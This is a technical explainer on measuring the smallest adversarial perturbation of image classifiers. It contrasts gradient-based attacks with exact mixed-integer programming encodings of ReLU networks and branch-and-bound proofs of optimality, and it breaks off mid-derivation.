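# Computing the smallest adversarial perturbation by exact optimisation: what a proof of optimality guarantees

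## The smallest change that alters a classifier's decision

The minimum adversarial distortion of an input is the distance from that input to the nearest valid input that a classifier labels differently. Researchers use it to measure robustness, since a larger distance means an image must be altered more before the classifier's decision changes. A heuristic attack estimates this distance by searching for nearby misclassified inputs, usually by following gradients, and keeping the closest one it finds. It does not establish whether a closer one exists. Exact optimisation finds the nearest such input and proves that no other is closer, but the proof takes far more computing time than the attack.

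### Scores, margins and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns one score for each class. Its decision is the class with the highest score. For a greyscale image, $x$ is a list of pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and an MNIST classifier returns ten scores, one for each digit. Most networks then turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which keeps their order and so doesn't change the decision.

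The margin is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class. If a classifier gives an image 7.1 for "4", 6.8 for "9" and less for every other digit, the margin is 0.3. Altering the pixels shifts all ten scores, and the decision changes when the margin falls below zero.

An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that the classifier labels differently from the original. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first noticed such examples in image classifiers, in work published in 2014. The changes can be very small. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner changed only the lowest-order bit of each pixel to make Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, mislabel images.

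A targeted change must produce one chosen wrong class, such as "9" for an image of a "4", while an untargeted change may produce any wrong class. The smallest untargeted change is the smallest of all the targeted ones, so on MNIST one can find it by solving nine targeted problems, one for each wrong digit, and keeping the smallest change.

### Measuring the size of a change

"Nearest" means nothing until someone picks a distance, and the literature mostly uses three. The L1 distance adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them, take the root. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels change. Take an image of three pixels, $x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9)$, and two ways of altering it:

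| | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Change to each pixel | −0.15, +0.15, −0.15 | −0.2, 0, −0.2 |
| New image | (0.05, 0.65, 0.75) | (0, 0.5, 0.7) |
| L1 distance | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| L2 distance | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| L∞ distance | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Change A is smaller than change B under L2 and L∞ but larger under L1. A minimum adversarial distortion is therefore defined only relative to a distance measure, and a classifier that looks robust under one measure may be weak under another.

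### The optimisation problem

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write the problem as

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x', x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_i f_i(x') \neq \lambda(x), \quad x' \in [0,1]^m,$$

where $d$ is the chosen distance, $\lambda(x)$ is the correct label of $x$, which for a correctly classified input is also the classifier's own, and $m$ is the number of pixels. The last condition keeps $x'$ valid: every pixel has to stay between 0 and 1.

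For a linear classifier one can solve this by hand. Let there be two classes and let the margin be $2x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 0.2$, which at the three-pixel image above comes to 0.6. Under L∞ every pixel may move by the same amount ε, and the most damaging choice moves each one against the sign of its weight. That takes $(2+1+1)\varepsilon = 4\varepsilon$ off the margin, which reaches zero at ε = 0.15. This is change A. (At exactly 0.15 the two scores tie, and any further step flips the decision.)

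Under L1, the smallest valid change is 0.4, and change B achieves it. Lowering the first pixel reduces the margin fastest because that pixel has the largest weight. But it starts at 0.2 and cannot go below 0, so it can take only 0.4 off the margin. The other 0.2 must come from a pixel with half the weight, which requires a further change of 0.2. Without the validity condition, lowering the first pixel by 0.3 would be enough, but its brightness would be negative.

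This kind of arithmetic does not work for neural networks. A network built from ReLUs (units that compute $\max(0, z)$) is piecewise linear, with different weights in each piece, and the number of pieces can be enormous. Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has any adversarial example within a given distance of an input is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. This is a worst-case result, and little follows from it about any particular trained network, but it explains why most people try a heuristic first.

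### How heuristic attacks search

The fast gradient method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step. It relies on the loss $L$, the number that training tries to make small and that grows as the classifier does worse on the correct label $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss. The method moves every pixel by the same amount in that direction,

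$$x' = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))\big),$$

and cuts off anything outside the valid range. This treats the network as if it were the linear classifier of the last section. For logistic regression, which really is linear, the step is exactly the most damaging one of its L∞ size. For a deep network it is a guess, though often a good one: with ε = 0.25 a network trained on MNIST misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Note that the method takes ε as given and spends all of it on nearly every pixel. It makes no attempt to find a small change.

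Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step at a smaller size. After each step, it moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε, or lies outside the valid range, back to the nearest permitted value. It then recomputes the gradient, so it can follow a curve in the loss that a single large step would overshoot. Users normally run it several times from random starting points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. PGD works at one fixed ε, called the perturbation budget, so finding a distance requires rerunning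 it at smaller and smaller budgets until it fails.

The Carlini-Wagner attack goes after the distance directly. Gradient descent copes badly with a hard condition such as "the label must change", so Carlini and Wagner turned the condition into a penalty and minimised

$$d(x, x') + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; 0\Big),$$

where $Z_i$ is the score of class $i$ and $t$ is the target. The penalty measures how far the target class still trails the leader, and it vanishes once the target is ahead. If the constant $c$ is too small, the search never leaves the original image. If it is too large, the search rushes over the boundary and lands further away than it needed to. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran 20 rounds of binary search over $c$, with 10,000 steps of gradient descent in each, and also proposed restarting from several random points. They report that the smallest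 working $c$ gave a distance within 5% of optimal 70% of the time, but "optimal" there means the best result over all values of $c$ they tried. Nobody knew the true minimum.

When one of these methods succeeds, it produces a concrete input that anyone can feed to the classifier. If that input lies at distance 0.2 from the original and gets a different label, the minimum adversarial distortion is at most 0.2. A successful attack gives only this upper bound, and a failed one gives no bound, because gradient descent can settle in a local minimum and miss adversarial examples closer to the original input.

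A default setting can affect how loose the upper bound is. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 attack implementations and scored each by how close it came to the smallest distances any of them found. The original code for APGD, a self-tuning version of PGD, scored 90.9% under L1 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The same algorithm scored 26% in a popular software library, because the library's default of five restarts instead of one used up the allowed computation before the attack had tried smaller budgets. Both scores are relative to the smallest distances the attacks found, which may be far from the true minimum.

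### Distance per input, or error at a fixed budget

Papers usually report robustness in one of two ways. The first is to give the minimum adversarial distortion of each test input, or the average. The second is to fix a budget ε and give the adversarial error, which is the fraction of test inputs that the classifier already gets wrong or would get wrong after some change within the budget. Many papers report robust accuracy instead, which is one minus the adversarial error. If $d_i$ is the minimum adversarial distortion of input $i$, set to zero where the classifier is already wrong, then the adversarial error at ε is the fraction of inputs with $d_i \leq \varepsilon$.

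So the distances determine the error at every budget, while an error measured at one budget gives only that value. This matters when comparing classifiers because their ranking can change with the budget. Suppose one classifier has distances of 0.04 on all four test images, and another has 0.01, 0.01, 0.20 and 0.20. At a budget of 0.03, the first has an adversarial error of 0% and the second 50%. At 0.05, the first has 100% and the second still has 50%. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the budget for 20 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that 17 moved at least five places in the ranking under L2.

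The fixed-budget question is the easier one to settle because it needs only a yes or no for each input. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a program that can settle it at any budget can also find the minimum distance by binary search. Ten answers narrow an interval of length 1 to less than 0.001.

Using an attack instead of a proof overstates the distances and understates the adversarial error, each by an unknown amount, so both measures make the classifier look more robust than it is.

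### Broken defences

That unknown amount has repeatedly turned out to be large. Defensive distillation, an early defence that trains a network on the softened outputs of another, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks then found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks, which showed that the earlier attacks had missed adversarial examples that existed.

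In the best-known case, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by the machine-learning conference ICLR. All nine claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network, and none offered a proof. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients: operations with no usable derivative, randomness at test time, or computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. These stop a gradient attack without usefully moving the decision boundary. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner worked around them, for instance by replacing a non-differentiable operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits set by the defences' designers. Adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial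 examples generated during training, was one of the two defences that held up.

An attack can also fail on a model that nobody designed to resist it. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 changes no decisions, so it changes no minimum adversarial distortion either. But the softmax probabilities then round to exactly 1 and 0, the computed gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 model in nearly this condition, and dividing its scores by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. They also tested over 50 published models with AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that needs no tuning. For 13 of them, robust accuracy was more than 10 percentage points below an already published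 figure.

By then researchers knew that they should tailor attacks to each defence, and many did. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past thirteen more published defences whose designers had tried to evaluate them this way.

Newer attacks have replaced the fast gradient method and the original Carlini-Wagner attack. In 2025 and 2026, the standard test at a fixed budget is AutoAttack, which the public leaderboard RobustBench uses. To measure distances, researchers run minimum-norm attacks such as FMN, DDN and PDPGD. These are much better tools, but the measured robustness still depends on the choice of attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that one ImageNet classifier has 48.4% robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, at the same budget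 and on the same 1,000 images. AutoAttack also overestimates the robustness of some defences. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes defences that add dummy classes to the output, which draw the attack in while leaving the defended decision unharmed.

Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to break a defence, so the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. This requires a lower bound, a proof that no adversarial example lies within some distance of the input, which more or better attacks cannot provide. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) gave this motive in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, where they computed some of the first proven minima for neural networks. Tjeng and colleagues sought the same guarantee using a mixed-integer solver.

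## Writing the network as a mixed-integer programme

A mixed-integer programme is an optimisation problem with linear constraints and a linear or quadratic objective, in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, estimate that solvers for such problems have become three to six orders of magnitude faster since the early 2000s, counting both better algorithms and faster hardware. Using one of these solvers requires writing the whole search for the nearest misclassified input, including the network itself, as a mixed-integer programme. For a ReLU network, this can be done without approximation.

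### One yes/no variable per ReLU

Each hidden unit of a ReLU network computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs, with fixed weights, and outputs $\max(0, z)$. The sum is linear, so the ReLU is the only nonlinear step. A ReLU is either off ($z \leq 0$, output 0) or on ($z \geq 0$, output $z$), and once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network becomes a chain of linear steps. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) shows formally that the inputs sharing a pattern $\pi$ of on and off states form a polyhedron (a region with flat sides), on which the scores equal $A_\pi x + c_\pi$ for a fixed matrix $A_\pi$ and vector $c_\pi$.

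In principle, one could solve a separate, ordinary problem for each on/off pattern of the ReLUs and keep the smallest distance. But a network with $N$ ReLUs has up to $2^N$ patterns, or about $10^{30}$ for $N = 100$. A mixed-integer programme covers all the patterns at once by giving each ReLU a variable $a$ that is 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", and the solver chooses its value.

The constraints have to tie $a$ to the behaviour of the ReLU. Suppose $z$ always lies between a lower bound $l < 0$ and an upper bound $u > 0$. Tjeng and colleagues write $y = \max(0, z)$ as

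$$y \geq 0, \qquad y \geq z, \qquad y \leq u\,a, \qquad y \leq z - l(1-a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Put $a = 0$. Then $y \leq u\,a$ becomes $y \leq 0$, which together with $y \geq 0$ forces $y = 0$. The constraint $y \geq z$ now requires $z \leq 0$, as it should, and $y \leq z - l$ holds automatically because $z$ is never below $l$. Now put $a = 1$. The last inequality becomes $y \leq z$, which together with $y \geq z$ forces $y = z$. Since $y \geq 0$, $z$ cannot be negative, and $y \leq u$ holds automatically. (At $z = 0$ either value of $a$ will do, and both give $y = 0$.)

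The constraints match the network exactly in both directions, which a proof of optimality requires. Every input to the network corresponds to a solution of the constraints, so the constraints don't exclude any adversarial example. Every solution also corresponds to a real input and the output the network computes for it, so the network misclassifies any adversarial example the solver returns.

People call this the big-M encoding because they often use one large constant $M$ in place of $l$ and $u$. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes it as still the most widely used encoding of ReLU networks.

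Many ReLUs need no yes/no variable. If $u \leq 0$, the unit is always off and $y = 0$; if $l \geq 0$, it is always on and $y = z$. Only unstable units, whose $z$ can take either sign in the region searched, need an $a$. For example, Tjeng and colleagues examined an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, trained for robustness, and allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.1. On average, they could prove that 3,130 of the ReLUs were always off and 1,553 were always on, which left about 121 unstable. A network with the same architecture but trained on PGD examples had about 546 unstable ReLUs.

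### Maximum functions, and layers that do not fit

Image classifiers often contain max-pooling layers, which replace a small block of values by the largest of them. To encode $y = \max(v_1, \dots, v_m)$ with $l_i \leq v_i \leq u_i$, Tjeng and colleagues give each candidate its own yes/no variable $a_i$ and require

$$y \geq v_i, \qquad y \leq v_i + (1 - a_i)(u_{\max,-i} - l_i), \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1,$$

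where $u_{\max,-i}$ is the largest upper bound among the other candidates. Exactly one $a_i$ equals 1, and for that candidate the two inequalities force $y = v_i$. Since $y$ must also be at least as large as every other value, $v_i$ has to be the maximum. For the rest, the extra term is just large enough that the inequality never bites.

Bounds also simplify the constraints for a maximum. Suppose three values lie in the ranges 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 to 0.9, and 0.3 to 0.7. The first can never be the maximum, because it is at most 0.4 and the second is at least 0.5, so the constraints can leave it out.

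Much of a typical image classifier needs no such device because fully connected layers, convolutions, average pooling, and the shortcut connections of residual networks are already linear. Batch normalisation and dropout are also linear once training is over.

Some networks that are not even continuous fit as well. Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, encoded networks whose units output only +1 or −1, according to the sign of their weighted sum $s$. With bounds $L \leq s \leq U$ and a yes/no variable $h$, they need only $s \leq U h$ and $s \geq L(1 - h)$, and the output is $2h - 1$. (When $s$ is exactly zero these inequalities permit either output, whereas the network always gives +1.)

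Linear constraints with a fixed number of yes/no variables can describe only finitely many flat-sided pieces, so they cannot exactly represent the graph of a sigmoid, a hyperbolic tangent or a GELU (a smooth relative of the ReLU, used in many language models). They also cannot exactly represent a product of two quantities that both depend on the input. Transformers contain such products in their attention layers, along with an internal softmax, so this method cannot encode them exactly. One can enclose a curve between piecewise-linear functions above and below it, but the minimum of the resulting relaxation is only a lower bound on the minimum adversarial distortion. One can leave out the softmax at the end of a classifier because it does not affect the decision.

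### The distance and the changed label

The L1 and L∞ distances contain absolute values, which are not linear. The standard remedy is to add variables that lie above the absolute values and let the minimisation push them down. Write $x$ for the original image, $x'$ for the altered one, and $j$ for a pixel:

| Distance | Added variables | Added constraints, for every pixel $j$ | Minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
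| L1 | one $\delta_j$ per pixel | $\delta_j \geq x'_j - x_j$ and $\delta_j \geq x_j - x'_j$ | $\sum_j \delta_j$ |
| L∞ | a single $r$ | $r \geq x'_j - x_j$ and $r \geq x_j - x'_j$ | $r$ |
| L2 | none | none | $\sum_j (x'_j - x_j)^2$ |

For L1, the constraints allow $\delta_j$ to exceed the actual change $|x'_j - x_j|$, but a larger value raises the objective, so the two are equal at the optimum. For the same reason, $r$ equals the largest change at the optimum. For L2, the programme minimises the squared distance, which has the same minimiser as the distance. This objective is quadratic, so the solver must handle mixed-integer quadratic programmes. None of the three norms adds a yes/no variable.

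The programme also needs a constraint that the label changes. For a targeted change from class $\lambda$ to class $t$, this is one linear inequality between the two classes' scores. For an untargeted change, we can either solve a separate programme for each wrong class, or encode the highest wrong score with the maximum constraints above and compare it with the score of $\lambda$. Tjeng and colleagues also discard any class whose score is always below that of some other class. On their 4,804-ReLU network with a budget of 0.1, this eliminated 6.6 of the ten labels on average.

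The wrong class's score $f_t(x')$ should be strictly higher than the right class's score $f_\lambda(x')$, but a solver cannot work with a strict inequality. There is usually no nearest input that satisfies it, because one can always move slightly closer to the boundary. Programmes therefore require only $f_t(x') \geq f_\lambda(x')$, which allows ties. *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) uses this constraint.

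In a ReLU network the optimum is always such a tie. Suppose the nearest solution $x^*$ had a margin strictly below zero. The margin is a continuous function of the input, so one could move from $x^*$ a tiny step back towards the original image and the margin would still be negative. The new point would be a valid image, because it lies on a straight line between two valid images, and it would be closer to the original. That contradicts the assumption that $x^*$ was nearest. (The argument fails for the binarised networks of Khalil and colleagues, whose margin can jump from positive to negative without passing through zero.)

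So the image the solver returns has two equal top scores, and its label depends on how the software breaks ties. Normally a slightly larger change produces a clear misclassification. The margin could conceivably touch zero and rise again, in which case the nearest clearly misclassified input is further away. In either case, no misclassified input is nearer than the distance the solver proves.

### A network with one ReLU, written out

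Take a classifier with a single input $x$ between 0 and 1 and two classes. Class A scores $0.9 - x$ and class B scores $6\max(0, 0.4 - x)$. The starting input is 0.5, where A wins by 0.4 to 0. The margin is

$$0.9 - x - 6\max(0,\, 0.4 - x).$$

The ReLU's input is $z = 0.4 - x$. As $x$ runs from 0 to 1, $z$ runs from 0.4 down to −0.6, so $l = -0.6$ and $u = 0.4$. With only one input, the L1, L2 and L∞ distances coincide; call the distance $d$. The full programme (with $x$ now standing for the altered input) is

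$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise} \quad & d \\
\text{subject to} \quad & d \geq x - 0.5, \quad d \geq 0.5 - x && \text{(distance from the start)} \\
& 0 \leq x \leq 1 && \text{(valid input)} \\
& z = 0.4 - x && \text{(weighted sum)} \\
& y \geq 0, \quad y \geq z && \text{(ReLU)} \\
& y \leq 0.4a, \quad y \leq z + 0.6(1 - a) && \text{(ReLU)} \\
& a \in \{0, 1\} && \text{(off or on)} \\
& 0.9 - x - 6y \leq 0 && \text{(B scores at least as high as A)}
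\end{aligned}
$$

We can check two points by hand. At $x = 0.2$, $z$ is 0.2, so $a$ must be 1 and $y$ must be 0.2. The margin is then $0.9 - 0.2 - 1.2 = -0.5$, so the point is feasible, at a distance of 0.3. At the starting input, $x = 0.5$, $z$ is −0.1. Choosing $a = 1$ would require both $y \leq -0.1$ and $y \geq 0$, which is impossible. Choosing $a = 0$ gives $y = 0$ and a margin of 0.4, which violates the last line. The starting input is therefore infeasible, as it should be. The minimum distance is 0.2, at $x = 0.3$, where both classes score 0.6, but proving this without a graph takes a search.

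The programme for an MNIST network has the same form, but with 784 inputs, one weighted sum for each unit, and a set of ReLU constraints for each unstable unit.

### Computing the bounds

Any valid $l$ and $u$ make the encoding exact, but the solver's speed depends heavily on how tight they are. This is because the solver starts with a much easier problem, the relaxation in which $a$ can be any number from 0 to 1 instead of only 0 or 1.

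To see what the relaxation permits, rewrite $y \leq u\,a$ as $a \geq y/u$ and substitute it into $y \leq z - l(1-a)$. Since $l$ is negative, this gives

$$y \leq \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

Together with $y \geq 0$ and $y \geq z$, this confines the pair $(z, y)$ to a triangle with corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The ReLU's graph follows the two lower sides. Gokavarapu proves that the triangle is the smallest convex region that contains this graph, given only $l$ and $u$. A wider range between $l$ and $u$ makes the triangle larger, so it admits more pairs that the ReLU could not produce.

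In the one-ReLU example, the true output at $x = 0.5$ is 0. The relaxation allows $y$ to be as high as 0.2 with bounds of −0.6 and 0.4, and as high as 0.45 with looser bounds of −1 and 1. Since the margin contains $-6y$, an error of 0.2 lowers it by 1.2, three times the margin at the starting input. Once an attack has found the tie at $x = 0.9$, the smallest perturbation cannot exceed 0.4, so only inputs between 0.1 and 0.9 need to be considered. The bounds on $z$ then shrink to −0.5 and 0.3, and the highest permitted $y$ falls to 0.15.

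Interval arithmetic is the fastest way to get bounds. It finds the largest possible weighted sum by setting each input with a positive weight to its highest value and each input with a negative weight to its lowest, and it finds the smallest by doing the opposite. These bounds are exact in the first hidden layer, where the pixels vary independently. In later layers, the method ignores that the units share the same inputs. Suppose two units in the first layer output $x$ and $1 - x$, with $x$ between 0 and 1, and a unit in the next layer computes $z$ as their sum minus 0.5. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts $z$ between −0.5 and 1.5 and the ReLU looks unstable, but $z$ is always 0.5. The error also compounds, because each layer's bounds are calculated from the loose bounds of the layer before.

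A linear programme does better by maximising (or minimising) $z$ subject to all the constraints of the earlier layers, with every $a$ relaxed. In the two-unit case it would account for the shared $x$ and return 0.5. This method requires solving up to two linear programmes for every unit. Keeping every $a$ at 0 or 1 gives the best possible bounds, but each bound then requires solving a mixed-integer programme. Tjeng and colleagues note that stopping such a calculation early still gives a valid bound.

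Their own procedure spends effort only where it can pay. It starts with interval arithmetic, and if that already fixes the sign of $z$, it stops, since no further precision would change the encoding. Only for the remaining units does it solve linear programmes. They measured what each part of this was worth on the 4,804-ReLU network by removing one improvement at a time, with the task of settling whether each test image had an adversarial example within an L∞ budget of 0.1:

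| Version of the programme | Mean time to compute bounds (s) | Mean time to solve (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.44 | 0.08 |
| Linear programmes for every bound, without trying interval arithmetic first | 7.66 | 0.11 |
| Bounds computed over all valid images, not just those within the budget | 1.49 (plus 3,593 once) | 56.47 |
| One symmetric bound $M$ in place of $l$ and $u$ | 4,465.11 | 133.03 |

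The symmetric version sets $M$ to the larger of $-l$ and $u$ and uses it on both sides, as several earlier programs did. In the one-ReLU example, this replaces 0.4 with 0.6 and raises the highest permitted $y$ at the starting input from 0.2 to 0.25. The change is small for a single unit, but across a whole network it multiplied the total time by about 1,300.

Bounds that are too wide keep the encoding mathematically exact but can cause errors in floating-point arithmetic. Bounds that are too narrow are worse because they exclude valid inputs. The solver could then miss the nearest adversarial example and report a distance that is too large as proven optimal.

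### Tighter encodings

The triangle is the tightest relaxation possible when only the range of $z$ is known, but it does not use the individual inputs that sum to $z$. For example, suppose $y = \max(0, v_1 + v_2 - 1)$, with $v_1$ and $v_2$ between 0 and 1, so that $z$ ranges from −1 to 1. At $v_1 = 1$, $v_2 = 0$, the true output is 0, but the relaxed big-M encoding permits any $y$ from 0 to 0.5. Adding the constraints $y \le v_1$ and $y \le v_2$, which always hold, would rule out every value except 0 at this point.

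Describing a unit this tightly in general takes either a number of constraints that grows exponentially with the number of inputs or an extra variable for each input. Tsay and colleagues proposed a compromise: divide the inputs of each unit into a few groups. Let $s_n$ be the weighted sum of group $n$, with bounds $L_n \leq s_n \leq U_n$, and let $b$ be the unit's constant term. Each group gets one new variable $q_n$, and (with $a = 1$ still meaning "on") the constraints are

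$$y = \sum_n q_n + a\,b \geq 0, \qquad \sum_n (s_n - q_n) + (1-a)\,b \leq 0,$$

$$a L_n \leq q_n \leq a U_n, \qquad (1-a) L_n \leq s_n - q_n \leq (1-a) U_n.$$

If $a = 1$, the last pair of inequalities forces $q_n = s_n$, so $y$ is the full weighted sum. If $a = 0$, every $q_n$ is zero and so is $y$. The encoding is therefore exact for any grouping. With a single group, it is equivalent to big-M. With one group per input, its relaxation is the tightest possible for a single unit whose inputs vary independently within their bounds. In the example above, two groups are enough to imply $y \leq v_1$ and $y \leq v_2$.

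They tested this on the problem of finding the smallest L1 change that turns an MNIST image into its second-likeliest class, with an hour for each problem. The networks had two hidden layers. Times are averages over the problems that all three encodings solved:

| Units per hidden layer | Big-M: solved (mean time) | Two groups: solved (mean time) | Four groups: solved (mean time) |
|---|---|---|---|
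| 50 | 52 (675 s) | 93 (151 s) | 89 (167 s) |
| 75 | 16 (547 s) | 37 (311 s) | 31 (424 s) |
| 100 | 7 (711 s) | 13 (573 s) | 10 (778 s) |

Two groups beat big-M at every size, but four groups did slightly worse than two. A tighter relaxation reduces the number of steps in the search, but the extra variables make each step slower. The trade-off shows more clearly in a related test of finding the most damaging change within an L1 budget of 5 on the network with 100 units per layer. Out of 100 problems, big-M solved 38, two groups 59, ten groups 31, and twenty groups 22. The best results came from grouping inputs with similar weights. With badly chosen groups and tight bounds, the method did worse than plain big-M.

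These networks are very small. Every encoding failed on most images with a network of only 200 hidden units, whereas Tjeng and colleagues handled 4,804 ReLUs in seconds. The main difference is that their test confined every pixel to within 0.1 of its original value, which made nearly all the ReLUs stable. A search for the minimum distance has no such limit unless someone supplies one, for instance from an attack.

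### Formulations written by language models

Since equivalent programmes can differ so much in speed, finding a good one is itself a search problem. *FormuEvo* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses language models for that search. One model receives a description of the problem and a working programme, and writes variants as code. A solver runs each variant on small instances, and the method keeps the fastest. Another model reads the solver's statistics, such as how loose the relaxation was or how many steps the search took, and suggests changes. The loop runs for five generations with a population of eight.

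One of their seven test problems is the one treated here, finding the smallest L1 change that makes a ReLU network choose a given wrong class. They evolved the programme on networks with 20 inputs, 80 hidden units and 10 outputs, then tested it on networks with twice as many of each. The geometric mean solving time fell from 69.5 to 21.4 seconds, and the number of problems solved within ten minutes rose from 71 to 86 out of 100. EvoCut, an earlier method in which a language model adds constraints to a fixed programme, barely improved on the starting point, with a mean of 67.6 seconds and 73 problems solved.

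Unlike the starting programme, the evolved one splits each pixel's change into an increase $d_j^+$ and a decrease $d_j^-$, each with its own limit, and minimises their sum. It also replaces the single $M$ for each ReLU with separate bounds $l$ and $u$. But Tjeng and colleagues' encoding, which the paper cites as the source of its standard formulation, already had separate bounds. So part of the improvement is a rediscovery, and the threefold speed-up is relative to a weaker baseline than the best human encoding. A comparison with the original 2017 constraints, or with the partition-based ones, would be more informative.

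Yuan and colleagues accept a variant if its optimal values match the known ones on the instances they try, which does not prove that it is equivalent on all others. That may be good enough for scheduling deliveries, but not for an optimality certificate, because a variant that wrongly excluded a few inputs could pass every test and later certify a distance that is too large. Here one can check the equivalence by hand. Any valid change is an increase or a decrease within the stated limits, the minimisation never uses both on the same pixel, and the ReLU constraints are the same four inequalities as before, with the roles of $a = 0$ and $a = 1$ exchanged.

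## How the search proves that nothing closer exists

A mixed-integer solver has to find a solution with a small distance and then show that no solution has a smaller one. Solvers do this with branch and bound, which rules out large groups of on/off patterns at once. Trying every pattern would also work but take far too long. The leading complete verifiers for neural networks also use branch and bound, according to *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026).

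### Relax, branch, discard

The search starts with the relaxation, in which every yes/no variable $a$ may take any value from 0 to 1. This is an ordinary linear programme, which a solver can handle quickly. Because the relaxation allows every true solution, its minimum is a lower bound on the minimum adversarial distortion. If every $a$ in its solution is 0 or 1, that solution is a true one and the search ends.

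Usually some $a$ comes out fractional, as if the ReLU were partly on. The solver picks one such variable and makes two copies of the programme, one with $a = 0$ and one with $a = 1$. Every true solution belongs to one of the copies, so the split excludes the fractional solution without losing any true ones. Each copy has its own relaxation, which gives a lower bound at least as high as before because of the extra constraint. Splitting the copies in turn produces a tree of subproblems, called nodes.

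Meanwhile, the solver keeps the closest adversarial example found so far, whose distance is the upper bound. It can get such an example from a relaxed solution in which every $a$ is a whole number, from its heuristics, or from the user, who may supply one found by an attack. The solver closes a branch if its linear programme has no solution, if its lower bound is at least as large as the best example's distance, or if every $a$ in its relaxed solution is a whole number. The lower bound for the whole problem is the smallest lower bound among the open branches, or the best example's distance if that is smaller. The search stops when the lower and upper bounds meet. It must eventually stop because the linear programme is exact once every $a$ is fixed.

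The order of the splits matters a great deal. *Lookahead Branching* points out that a poor choice near the top of the tree makes the verifier duplicate work further down. (For the L2 distance, each node is a convex quadratic programme instead of a linear one, but the search is the same.)

### Solving the one-ReLU example

In the one-ReLU network of the previous section, the margin is $0.9 - x - 6\max(0, 0.4 - x)$ and the starting input is 0.5. With $a = 0.5$, the relaxation allows $y$ to be as large as 0.2 at that input. Class B at least ties there when $6y \geq 0.4$, and $y = 0.2$ satisfies this. The relaxed programme therefore has a solution at the starting input, so the first lower bound is 0, which gives no information.

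The solver now branches on the only yes/no variable:

| Node | What the constraints become | Lower bound | Nearest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation | $a$ anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0 | $x = 0.5$ (not a true solution) |
| "Off", $a = 0$ | $y = 0$, so $x \geq 0.9$ | 0.4 | $x = 0.9$ |
| "On", $a = 1$ | $y = 0.4 - x$, so $5x \leq 1.5$ | 0.2 | $x = 0.3$ |

Both branches end in true solutions, so the minimum adversarial distortion is the smaller of the two distances, 0.2. If the solver had opened the "on" branch first, it could have discarded the "off" branch as soon as it computed the bound of 0.4, because every solution in that branch is at least that far away.

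Gradient descent misses the nearest tie here. At $x = 0.5$ the ReLU is off and the margin is $0.9 - x$, which falls as $x$ rises. An attack that follows the slope therefore moves right and reaches the tie at $x = 0.9$, a distance of 0.4, which is twice the minimum. To reach the nearer tie at 0.3, it would have to move left, where the margin rises from 0.4 to 0.5 before it falls. Restarting from a point below 0.4 would find the nearer tie, but with 784 pixels nobody knows in advance where to restart.

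Sometimes the solver does not need to branch at all. Suppose we ask only whether an adversarial input exists within 0.15 of the start. Then $x$ lies between 0.35 and 0.65, and the bounds on $z = 0.4 - x$ shrink to $l = -0.25$ and $u = 0.05$. The upper side of the relaxation's triangle is now

$$y \leq \frac{0.05\,(z + 0.25)}{0.30} = \frac{0.65 - x}{6},$$

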